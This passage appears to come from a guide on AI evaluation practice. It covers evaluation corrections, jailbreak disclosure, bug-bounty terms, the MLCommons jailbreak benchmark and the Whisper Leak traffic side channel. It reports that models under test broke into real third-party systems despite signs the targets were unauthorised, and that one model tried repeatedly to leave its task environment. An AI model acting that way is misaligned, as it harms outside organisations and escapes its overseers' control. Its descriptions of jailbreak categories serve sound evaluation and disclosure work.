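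Anthropic restarted the models at points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw, to separate the models' conduct from the fault. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The internal model had stopped by itself in the original run, which Anthropic presented in July as an encouraging sign. It carried on in most of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck.

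These experiments support both the finding that Irregular and Anthropic failed to make sure the environment was isolated and the finding that Mythos 5 was willing to continue despite considerable evidence that it could do real harm. Irregular's view is that the incident reveals nothing notable about the "capabilities or behavior" of any particular model. That is reasonable for capabilities, because the site with the matching name was easy to break into, but not for behaviour, because the models reacted differently to similar evidence.

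US agencies have since adopted a definition that also separates the model's conduct from the test's configuration. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Exploiting a weakness that a person introduced by mistake can count, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The model and the people who misconfigured the test can therefore both be at fault.

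### What a correction should contain

The agencies' ten voluntary practices include keeping evidence, contacting affected parties and informing the public. They deal with incidents, but a fault in a test can also make published scores wrong. A correction to a score should identify the affected runs, describe the configuration, give the old and new results, and carry a date. For the invented test of 100 tasks, it could read:

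> Correction, 4 December 2026: On 12 November we reported that Model X 2.1 solved 50 of 100 cyber tasks. A fault in version 3.2 of our test harness, which we used for all 100 runs, left the test network connected to the internet. In 10 runs the model copied the answer from a website. We closed the connection and repeated all 100 tasks on 1 December, and the model solved 43. Our results for other models come from version 3.1, which did not have this fault.

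The last sentence is as useful to readers as the new score. Anthropic and Irregular described the intrusions but did not say whether the open connection had changed any capability scores. It could have raised some scores if models looked up answers, as GPT-5 did on Cybench. Other scores could be too low, because a model that cannot reach its intended target fails regardless of its skill. In the fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to leave it, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

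The description of the configuration has to make clear what went wrong, because different faults need different remedies. Anthropic called the cause both a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding" with its partner, Irregular, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) used "misunderstanding". A misconfiguration means that someone set up the connection by mistake, while a misunderstanding could mean that Irregular switched it on deliberately and assumed Anthropic knew.

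An evaluator should also explain how she searched for affected runs. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic noticed them in August while collecting material for METR's independent investigation, then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. METR (2026) left room for later discoveries when it reported on its own tests, writing that after "an initial scan" it currently had no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

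Dates let readers tell which version of a claim they have seen. Anthropic added a dated note to its July post when it corrected the name of an evaluation. However, it used a separate post to withdraw its much more important claim about Claude's beliefs, and readers of the July post may never see the withdrawal. AISI revised GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones without explanation. The Record reported that Irregular had not said whether it had notified affected third parties, but Irregular's post does say so. Without a dated list of changes, readers can't tell whether The Record overlooked that statement or Irregular added it later.

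### Contracts that guarantee tracing

A commentary in SC Media proposes that companies buying AI evaluations should write this kind of tracing into their contracts. The evaluator would keep a dated record of every run, including the harness version, the network access, the targets, and the model and its safeguards. If it found a serious fault in an environment, even during someone else's test, it would have to tell every client whose runs had used that environment. Clients could also ask which of their past runs the fault had affected.

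The summer's events support the proposal. When The Record asked Irregular whether the problem had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, the firm declined to say. A smaller client with a contractual right to an answer would not have had to rely on news reports. Such records also make corrections more precise, and keeping them should cost little compared with running the tests.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to verify isolation before each evaluation, confirm that every task is solvable, state what is in scope and monitor runs as they happen. These rules make faults less likely, but they don't help anyone find earlier runs affected by a newly discovered fault.

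A record is useful only if it describes the real environment. Anthropic believed that the tests were offline, and a record copied from its prompts would have repeated the error. The evaluator should therefore test the connection at the start of each run and save the result. The contract also needs to define a "material" fault, because an evaluator worried about its reputation may count few faults as material. Any unintended connection to the internet should qualify.

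The client might learn that a published score is wrong and keep quiet, so the contract should also require whichever party published the score to correct it. But even a good contract binds only the evaluator and its client, and the organisations that the models broke into have no contract with either. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security firm Mitiga similarly complains that the agencies' guidance is written for those who train and test agents rather than for those whom the agents harm. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the gap is real. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's review learned of the intrusions only because Anthropic told them.

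## Reporting flaws to developers before publication

If an evaluator publishes a flaw in a commercial model as soon as she finds it, attackers can use it while the developer is still working on a repair. If she tells only the developer, it may do nothing, and customers will go on using the product without knowing about the flaw. Software researchers settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes after an agreed period. This works well for some AI flaws, but many developers offer no proper channel for reporting a jailbreak.

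### Five steps from report to publication

Suppose a researcher finds that an online shop's password-reset page lets anyone take over an account. She writes to the shop's security team and explains how to repeat the attack (the report). The team confirms receiving her message (acknowledgement), then tries the attack on a test account to check that the flaw is real (reproduction). The shop's programmers correct the page (the fix). The researcher then describes the flaw in public, often on the same day that the shop does (publication).

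The time between report and publication is called the embargo. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper of the AI safety programme MATS and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI write that it customarily lasts a few months. Researchers could traditionally warn other affected companies in private during an embargo. The end date gives the developer a reason to hurry, because the flaw will become public whether or not the developer has fixed it.

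When a flaw is in a component that many companies use, someone has to coordinate their response. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done this since 1988. It takes in reports, arranges fixes among the affected vendors and then publishes advisories. Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay researchers for valid reports.

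### Why AI flaws fit the steps badly

Flaws in a model are harder to reproduce because the same prompt can fail on one try and succeed on the next. If a jailbreak works 10% of the time and the developer tries it five times, the chance that it fails every time is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The developer would need 29 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. If the evaluator reports only that a prompt works, the developer may therefore sincerely reply that it does not. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. Five of them gave poor reproducibility as a reason for rejecting some AI flaws.

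The fix is also less clear. A programmer can repair a reset page by changing a few lines of code, but no single line makes a model answer a harmful request. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's argument that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to a similar argument from Google because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The Fable 5 case partly supports both sides because Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique but had to accept more refusals of harmless requests. An evaluator who writes that a developer "fixed" a jailbreak should give its success rates before and after the change.

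Many jailbreaks work on several developers' models, so one company's repair leaves the others exposed. If 11 companies share a flaw and each independently has a 90% chance of repairing it within the embargo, the chance that all of them finish in time is 0.9¹¹, or about 31%. The evaluator would therefore probably have to extend the embargo for the slowest company or publish while some companies' models are still vulnerable. She may also not know every company involved, since many companies build applications on another developer's model without disclosing which one.

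Companies also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Piao and colleagues found 48 policies that mentioned AI flaws and counted how often they accepted or rejected each kind:

| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
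| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accept reports of flaws that expose customers' data or their own intellectual property, but are much less willing to accept reports about what a model writes. Eight companies rejected reports for insufficient security impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as expected. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded harmful answers already available online, a criterion similar to capability gain in Anthropic's severity scale. A reporter can avoid part of this dispute by citing the developer's rule that the model's answer breaks.

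### Whisper Leak

A flaw that two Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 shows how disclosure can work when many companies share a weakness that none can remove completely. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece:

**size(encrypted piece) = size(original piece) + C**, where C is a constant

An internet provider, or someone on the same café network, can record these sizes and the gaps between them. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the pattern reveals a conversation's topic. They recorded encrypted traffic from 28 models answering 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, with each version asked 100 times, and up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to distinguish the money laundering traffic from the rest.

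McDonald and Bar Or projected that, for 17 of the 28 models, an eavesdropper could pick out a fifth of the money-laundering conversations with 100% precision (no false alarms), even if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on that topic. The leak itself is well established, but the 100% figure is fragile. Other figures in the paper imply that each test contained only about 2,340 unrelated questions, and a single false alarm among them would have cut the projected precision to under 5%. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading these projections conservatively.

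Providers can pad each piece with random text, send several words at once or mix in fake pieces. Each measure makes the attack less accurate but doesn't stop it. Padding lowered a summary score for the attack on one Microsoft-hosted model from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or judged that the remaining leak was probably no longer a practical risk with current techniques.

They began notifying providers in June 2025 and published in November:

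| Month in 2025 | Provider | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Mitigated the flaw |
| August | xAI | Addressed the flaw |
| September | Mistral AI | Deployed fixes |
| October | Microsoft | Rated the risk as moderate and deployed fixes for the models it hosts |

McDonald and Bar Or state that they collected all their results before the providers deployed fixes. Mistral Large's attack score of 100%, at the top of the results table, therefore describes the service as it was before September 2025, and quoting it in the present tense would be unfair to Mistral. The statement about timing appears only near the end of the paper and would have been better placed beside the table, with the dates of the tests.

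They are equally careful about the providers that did not act. They write that some declined to make changes, "citing various rationales", and that several did not respond "despite multiple follow-up attempts". They attribute the differences to how organisations weigh such risks and accuse nobody of negligence. Leaving these providers unnamed spares them public blame, but customers can't tell from the paper which providers are still exposed. Readers may suspect every provider missing from the list of fixes, including any that had a good reason to decline.

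An evaluator can name every provider without blaming any of them if she gives dates and the provider's own reason. In this example, the first entry uses the paper's facts and the other two are invented:

> We notified Mistral AI, Provider Y and Provider Z in June 2025. Mistral AI deployed fixes in September 2025, and our results are from before those fixes. In July, Provider Y declined to make changes, saying that its service already sends words in groups. Provider Z had not replied by 1 November, despite two reminders.

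"We had received no reply" is better than "Provider Z ignored us", because the message may have gone to the wrong team.

McDonald and Bar Or say they notified 28 providers, but the results table lists 28 models from only 11 providers. They may have notified companies whose models they did not test, or confused the two counts. The number needs correcting or explaining because readers can't tell whether the four named fixes amount to 14% of the notified providers (4 of 28) or 36% (4 of 11).

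The researchers published their source code while some providers remained exposed, as coordinated disclosure allows once the embargo ends. The code helps eavesdroppers, but publication also helps potential victims, who can avoid sensitive subjects on networks they don't trust once they know about the leak. People whom a criminal might harm with the help of a jailbroken model can't protect themselves this way.

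### Where to send a jailbreak

xAI addressed Whisper Leak within about two months. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the company a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He used the address that the company, now called SpaceXAI, gives for model issues, and he says he received only an automated reply. The company may have acted without telling him. But a reporter who hears nothing can't know whether to wait or warn others.

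According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google's alternative is the feedback buttons in its product. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they could flag an answer as unsafe but could not describe the method that produced it, and they received no acknowledgement.

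When Google launched a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, it said that such a programme isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues", according to SecurityWeek. Google says these issues need long-term work across disciplines. In the policy that Piao and colleagues examined, it also said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Whether one user can harm another through the product is a sensible test for ordinary security flaws. It does not fit weapons advice, because the user who asks for the advice is the attacker and the victims are outside the session. The need for long-term work is a reason not to promise a quick fix, but Google could still acknowledge reports and pass them to the right team.

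Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may also keep companies silent, because a record that a company knew of a risk could later help someone prove negligence. They cite legal scholars who raised this concern in 2024, and OpenAI's support in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability. OpenAI later withdrew that support. This shows that companies care about liability, but it is not evidence that liability explains any particular unanswered report.

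Piao and colleagues found no public reporting channel at 36% of the 264 companies they studied, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. These figures are a poor guide to the best-known models, because only 8% of the companies that provide models had no channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data-science platforms. Companies may also act on reports of AI flaws that their policies do not mention. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, repaired a prompt-injection flaw although its policy did not mention such flaws. The study covers policies up to August 2025, so it predates Google's new programme and the current terms at OpenAI and Anthropic.

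### What reporters have to sign

Researchers who want to be paid for a jailbreak usually have to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The terms differ more by subject than by company:

| Programme | What it covers | Who can report | What they may publish | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Only that the programme exists and that they take part, unless Anthropic agrees to more | Up to $35,000 |
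| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks for biological risks | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | The April 2026 terms put all prompts, answers, findings and messages under the NDA | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, cyber | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone, without an NDA | Their findings, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic | None |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), whose disclosure ban explicitly covers jailbreaks Anthropic has already resolved. The second combines the higher reward announced in July in OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) with the confidentiality clause in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*. The July announcement mentions an NDA but doesn't describe what it covers. The terms of Anthropic's cyber programme come from the description by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who add that researchers may report the same jailbreak to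 other affected companies.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the two paid programmes cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the published terms mention only biology. This strengthens their complaint, since someone with a jailbreak for chemical weapons can't use either programme. They also ask for reporting channels that stay open all year instead of for a month or two, but both biology programmes were already running continuously when they wrote.

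Researchers have some ways to report flaws outside the bounties, so their phrase "no safe disclosure method" is not quite accurate. HackerOne's 2024 post *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives an email address for reporting any safety problem in Anthropic's models. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks in general, but according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, OpenAI may reward a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear remedy. These options are much weaker than a channel with a deadline for replies, and they don't settle whether the researcher was allowed to run the test.

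Developers also grade the reports themselves. Anthropic bases its payments on an internal rubric and decides at its own discretion whether a jailbreak reveals enough harmful information. As with the severity scale, the developer has a reason to give low grades, and a researcher who cannot see the rubric cannot dispute the grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rubrics and allow appeals to an independent expert. Both have an interest in the outcome, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers. However, anyone can check most of their points against the published terms.

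### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to want some secrecy. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, anyone can use it until the developer responds. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, publication can therefore raise a jailbreak's score even though the model hasn't changed, and graders can raise it further if the flaw will take a long time to patch. A jailbreak can still be sensitive after it is fixed, because a small variation might work on the same model, or the original might work on another developer's model.

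These are reasons to withhold prompts and harmful answers, but not to make a researcher get permission to say, a year after the repair, that a universal jailbreak once existed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal is about right. NDAs would cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but allow a general description once the developer has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. Researchers could also warn governments and other affected developers at any time. Under current terms, a researcher whose jailbreak works on two companies' models may break her agreement with one by telling the other.

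The NDAs also make published evidence misleading. Suppose a participant finds a universal jailbreak of Model X, and the developer pays her, fixes the flaw and refuses to let her publish. Outsiders will see only that nobody has reported one. An evaluator reviewing public evidence on a model should therefore not treat a lack of published jailbreaks from such a programme as a sign of strong safeguards.

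Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because of outside pressure, since the company set up that channel after the government's action against Fable 5. The timing fits their explanation, but the subject may matter too. A software company can repair a flaw that a jailbroken model has found, whereas nobody can withdraw instructions for making a pathogen. That difference would justify keeping more of the model's biology answers secret, but not banning any mention of resolved jailbreaks.

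### Standard reports, legal protection and routing

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a 2025 paper by 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy. To make reporting easier, the 2025 paper proposes a standard flaw report that identifies the system, the time of the test, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. For flaws in a model's output, the reporter should also state how often the bad output appears. This would help with the reproduction problem described above, because a developer who knows that a jailbreak works 10% of the time will not give up after five tries.

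The same paper asks developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. Researchers need one because terms of service often forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, which, read broadly, could include ordinary safety tests. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws, but in only 18% of the others. The promise binds only the company that makes it, so it doesn't protect a researcher from prosecution. It also wouldn't by itself stop the company from closing her account.

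Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, turned the idea of a standard report into a working tool. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had 7 to 53 fields. Only three let reporters stay anonymous. Researchers who had found a flaw in several companies' models often had to enter much the same information in several forms.

FLARE-AI replaces them with one form of up to 30 fields, six of them required. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, FLARE-AI directs her to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, it produces a file that the recipients' software can read. She can download the file and send it herself, or use FLARE-AI to send it to several recipients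 at once, including developers, incident databases and CERT/CC. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy, so it does not build up a store of unrepaired flaws that attackers could steal.

Longpre and colleagues have tested the form by having security researchers use it to report real flaws they had found earlier, but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Developers can still ignore the reports they receive.

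Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would check who is submitting a report, grade the jailbreak against a common rubric with help from outside specialists, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the researcher publish and pay her from a fund financed by the developers. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. Longpre and Appel describe a similar body, the Disclosure Coordination Center, for all kinds of AI flaws.

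A clearinghouse would have to protect its collection of working jailbreaks, and developers who pay for the bounties and help write the rubric could influence the grades. Developers would also have to accept an embargo that ends without their consent. They have less reason to accept this than software companies had, because researchers can usually publish a software flaw after the deadline, while a working jailbreak for weapons advice may never be safe to publish in full.

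### An evaluator with nowhere to report

Suppose an evaluator finds a jailbreak that gets models from four developers to answer most requests about chemical weapons. Neither biology programme covers it. She can stay silent, which leaves the developers unaware, or publish the method, which gives it to anyone who wants such a weapon.

A standard report would help her explain the flaw, and a safe harbour would reduce her legal risk. With FLARE-AI she could notify all four developers and CERT/CC on the same day, and if one developer had no working channel, a coordinator would still know about the problem. The developers might still not fix the flaw. If two of them haven't replied when the embargo ends, she faces the same choice as before, though she can now show that she tried to report the flaw to them.

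Her best course is then to publish the result without the method. For one of the four models, she could write:

> On 12 October 2026 we used one jailbreak on Model X 2.1 through the developer's API, and the model gave usable answers to 61 of our 72 requests about chemical weapons. We told the developer and CERT/CC the same day. By 1 December we had received only an automated reply from the developer. The jailbreak still worked on that date in 9 of 10 tries. We are not publishing the method or the answers.

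An evaluator who publishes the date she reported a flaw and the result of her retest gives customers and officials the facts they need to question the developer. Readers can also see how long the developer has had the report. If the retest shows that the method still works, attackers learn this too, which may encourage them to look for it. This risk is greater when few people suspected that the model could be broken. She could reduce it by leaving out the retest, but then readers would not know whether the danger was still present.

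Readers also can't check her claim, because she is withholding the evidence, and the developer can call the result exaggerated. A clearinghouse would be most useful here, because its specialists could repeat the jailbreak in private and publish a short statement that it worked, with the model version, the date and the number of tries. Until one exists, she can ask a government institute or another evaluator with secure facilities to do the same, and name them in the report if they agree.

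## What evaluators publish and what they withhold

When an evaluator withholds a jailbreak method, readers have to take less on trust if they know what she withheld and why, and if an outsider can check the evidence privately. MLCommons, an association that runs AI benchmarks, published its first jailbreak results for named models in October 2026 and gave an unusually full account of these decisions.

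### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. It used 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories. Each model answered the requests as written, then versions disguised with 11 known jailbreaks. Several language models together judged each answer safe or unsafe.

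The main measure is the resilience gap, which is how much worse a model does under attack:

**Resilience gap = unsafe rate under attack − unsafe rate without an attack**

Across all eight models, the unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap varied widely by category:

| Category | Without an attack | Under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
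| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

These rates pool all eight models, so the 1.56% for violent crimes stands for 3 unsafe answers out of 192.

The average gap of 7.57 points describes few of the models well. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones averaged about zero. Three of those five (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Google's Gemma 4 31B) gave unsafe answers less often under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have recognised the attacks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or given answers that the judge could not decode. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it would be wrong to report that jailbreaks make these models safer.

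The comparison by size depends partly on where MLCommons set the cutoff. It defined small models as those with up to 31 billion parameters, yet it counted Gemma 4 31B as large. Counting Gemma as small would reduce the small models' average gap from about 21 points to about 16 or less.

MLCommons kept only requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely in a screening round, and among those it preferred requests that most models had handled safely. Because of this selection, the 11.08% does not estimate how often models give unsafe answers to harmful requests in general.

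The judge's error rates are harder to interpret. On 859 answers that people had labelled, nearly all of them by a single reviewer, the judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. If α is the true share of unsafe answers, the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues gives:

**Expected unsafe rate = 83.6% × α + 37.9% × (1 − α)**

With these error rates, a model that never gave an unsafe answer would still be rated unsafe on 37.9% of its answers. But the measured rate under attack was only 18.65%, and the most successful type of attack, role-play and templates, reached only 35.7%. The judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of the benchmark's answers than of the labelled ones, perhaps because more of the benchmark's answers were plain refusals. Readers therefore cannot use the published error rates to correct the scores. Maple and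 colleagues warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise.

### What MLCommons withholds

MLCommons divides its evidence between the public and authorised reviewers:

| Subject | Public | For authorised reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Names, overall grades and resilience gaps | Each model's results by hazard category and by type of attack |
| Attacks | Broad types and their pooled success rates | The specific attacks, the disguised prompts and the code |
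| Judge | Stages, marking scheme and error rates | The models it consists of, their instructions and the thresholds |
| Records | Results by hazard category, pooled across models | Full prompts, answers and human labels |

Evaluators withhold the attacks partly because criminals could use them, especially against open-weight models, which nobody can repair centrally. Developers could also train their models to pass the test without making them more robust. Withholding the attacks does not fully prevent this for now, because MLCommons took the 264 requests from a public set of about 12,000. It plans to draw on a private set in future.

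MLCommons treated every release of results as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm it could realistically cause. For indiscriminate weapons, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across models. For child sexual exploitation, specialists advised publishing results for each model to help organisations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons expects to do so in a later version.

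For now, MLCommons withholds each model's results in every category because they are not accurate enough. Each model answered only 24 undisguised requests per category. Even if none of a model's 24 answers were unsafe, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true rate of unsafe answers would run from 0% to 14%. MLCommons requires a margin of error for results this sensitive, but its judge cannot supply a full one because it returns only a yes or a no.

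This is a good rule, but MLCommons should have applied it to the overall grades too. Those grades are based on many more answers, but extra answers do not remove a judge's bias towards or against a particular model. MLCommons argues that grading each model relative to a reference model offsets part of the error, but concedes that errors may differ between models. Without the judge's error rates for each named model, readers cannot tell whether a difference in grades comes from the models or the judge.

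Maple and colleagues disclosed that they had used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B to write the prompts for one attack and then tested the same model, which may have hurt its result. They calculate that dropping this attack could lower Qwen's unsafe rate by at most (1 − R)/10, where R is the rate with the attack included. If R were 40%, the new rate would be at least 34%. They say Qwen's grade would not change. But they had also used Qwen to choose the most effective settings for the attacks in general, and the calculation doesn't cover the advantage this gave the attacks against Qwen.

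MLCommons says authorised auditors and trusted researchers can see the full evidence under controlled conditions. The only outside check it reports so far is a review of the attack code by an unnamed member organisation. One of the paper's authors works at Google DeepMind, and two of the eight models tested are Google's, so a review by a named organisation with no model in the test would be more convincing.

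MLCommons left closed models out of its benchmark, partly because it needed to keep its prompts secret and could not control what the models' developers would do with them, and partly because the developers' terms may forbid such tests. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence about the closed models behind many commercial products.

### Rules for advertising a grade

A company that gets a good grade will want to advertise it. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* set out what companies may claim about AILuminate, the family of benchmarks that includes the jailbreak test. As of November 2025, the guidelines did not mention the jailbreak benchmark, but they covered results from "any AILuminate test".

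A company may quote only official results that MLCommons has published. It has to name the exact system, the benchmark, its version and language, and the date it retrieved the result. It may compare the result only with others from the same version and language, and it may not suggest that MLCommons endorses the product. An advertisement in the required style could read:

> Model X 2.1 received the grade "Good" on the English (US) MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0. We retrieved this result from MLCommons on 3 December 2026.

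This is much better than "MLCommons certifies Model X as safe", but the advertisement should also explain what "Good" means, because most customers will not know. A model gets this grade if its rate of unsafe answers is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference model's. If the reference model gave unsafe answers 10% of the time, "Good" would cover everything from just over 5% to just under 15%.

The grade also applies only to the configuration that MLCommons tested. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* says that any change affecting how the system works end to end, such as a new system prompt, makes it a different system. A company that sells an assistant built on Kimi K2.6 should therefore not advertise Kimi's grade as its own.

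The ban on unofficial results stops companies from running a practice test 20 times and advertising the best score. Read literally, it also stops an outside researcher from reporting that she ran the practice test and got a worse score than the official one. MLCommons could allow such reports if the researcher clearly labels them unofficial and publishes her configuration.

NIST has a narrower rule for its GenAI evaluations. It may publish rankings of the participants, but a participant needs written permission from both NIST and the competitor to name a competitor in a comparative advertisement.

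### Tiers that depend on the result

MLCommons fixed most of its levels by type of material. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lets the result of a test change the level. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information from tests of biological risk as follows:

| Tier | Who may see it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, models tested, main findings, limitations |
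| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Detailed methods, fully specified threat models, detailed analysis |
| 3 | Only those who need the information to act, such as the model's developer | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

If an evaluator tests a model with biology questions and the model does no better than a search engine, she can publish its name and score. If the same test reveals a way to get dangerous instructions from the model, she moves the method to tier 3 and may have to remove the model's name from tier 1. She can share the method more widely once the developer has fixed the flaw, or after a set period such as 12 months.

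The Forum's advice on naming models is inconsistent. It recommends naming a model if the results would not significantly increase biological risk or if the model is already publicly available. But it also says evaluators should not publish which model has an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase that risk. These recommendations conflict when a publicly available model has such a vulnerability.

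An evaluator who chooses what to publish after seeing the results can also reveal what she meant to withhold. If she announces tests of four models and publishes scores for three, readers will suspect a problem with the fourth. She can avoid this by deciding before the test to withhold a whole category of results for every model until a fixed date.

The tiers may also distort the public record. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when an evaluator claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check such claims. When a model does have the ability, evaluators may publish little more than a risk level. Both policies are reasonable, but together they give the public detailed evidence for reassuring findings and little for alarming ones. Developers benefit from this imbalance, and the Forum drew on its member companies' views in writing the tiers.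 Independent specialists with access to tier 2 could partly correct it by publishing whether they agree with the risk level.

### Proving that the evidence has not changed

An auditor who gets restricted files needs to know that the published result is based on them. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) offers a way to check. It catalogues 41 ways language models can come to treat unverified text as instructions, and Schwarz tested most of them on three commercial models and a small one he ran himself.

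Schwarz's public material includes his protocol, scoring rules, summary figures and sanitised prompts. Where a model wrote something close to working attack code, he replaced details such as file paths and system calls with placeholders but kept the order of the steps. This lets readers see what kind of failure occurred, though a skilled attacker might fill some of the gaps. The full transcripts are available in confidence to the affected developers and to reviewers at scientific venues.

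Schwarz also restricts the "model-to-provider mappings", although he publishes the names of all four models. Anyone who reads "gpt-4o" knows that the provider is OpenAI, so this restriction protects very little.

He offers reviewers and developers a cryptographic commitment for the restricted archive. He does not specify the method, but a common one uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. One such function, SHA-256, turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

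The researcher first picks a long random number *r*, joins it to the archive and computes the fingerprint:

**c = SHA-256(r ‖ archive)**, where ‖ means "joined to"

The evaluator publishes the fingerprint *c* on the day he publishes the results. Months later, he gives an auditor the archive and *r*, and she recalculates *c* from them. If she gets the same value, the archive has not changed since that day, because altering even one character of a transcript would produce a different fingerprint.

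The random number *r* matters most when the secret has few possible values. Suppose a report calls four known models A, B, C and D, and the researcher commits to the list that pairs letters with names. Only 24 lists are possible, so without *r* anyone could compute all 24 fingerprints and see which one matches.

A commitment doesn't prove that the transcripts were genuine or that the researcher included every run. Schwarz also offers it only to reviewers and affected developers. If he gave two of them different archives with different fingerprints, they would notice only if they compared what they received. Printing *c* in the paper would prevent this, and the random number would keep *c* from revealing anything about the contents.

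### Naming or coding the models

MLCommons has tried both approaches. Its earlier jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, covered 39 text models but didn't identify them in the results, because MLCommons' policy is to remove names from reports on benchmarks still in development. MLCommons' main finding was that 35 of the 39 models got lower grades under attack, which is enough to show that the weakness was widespread, even without names. But a buyer could not find out whether her own model was one of the four exceptions.

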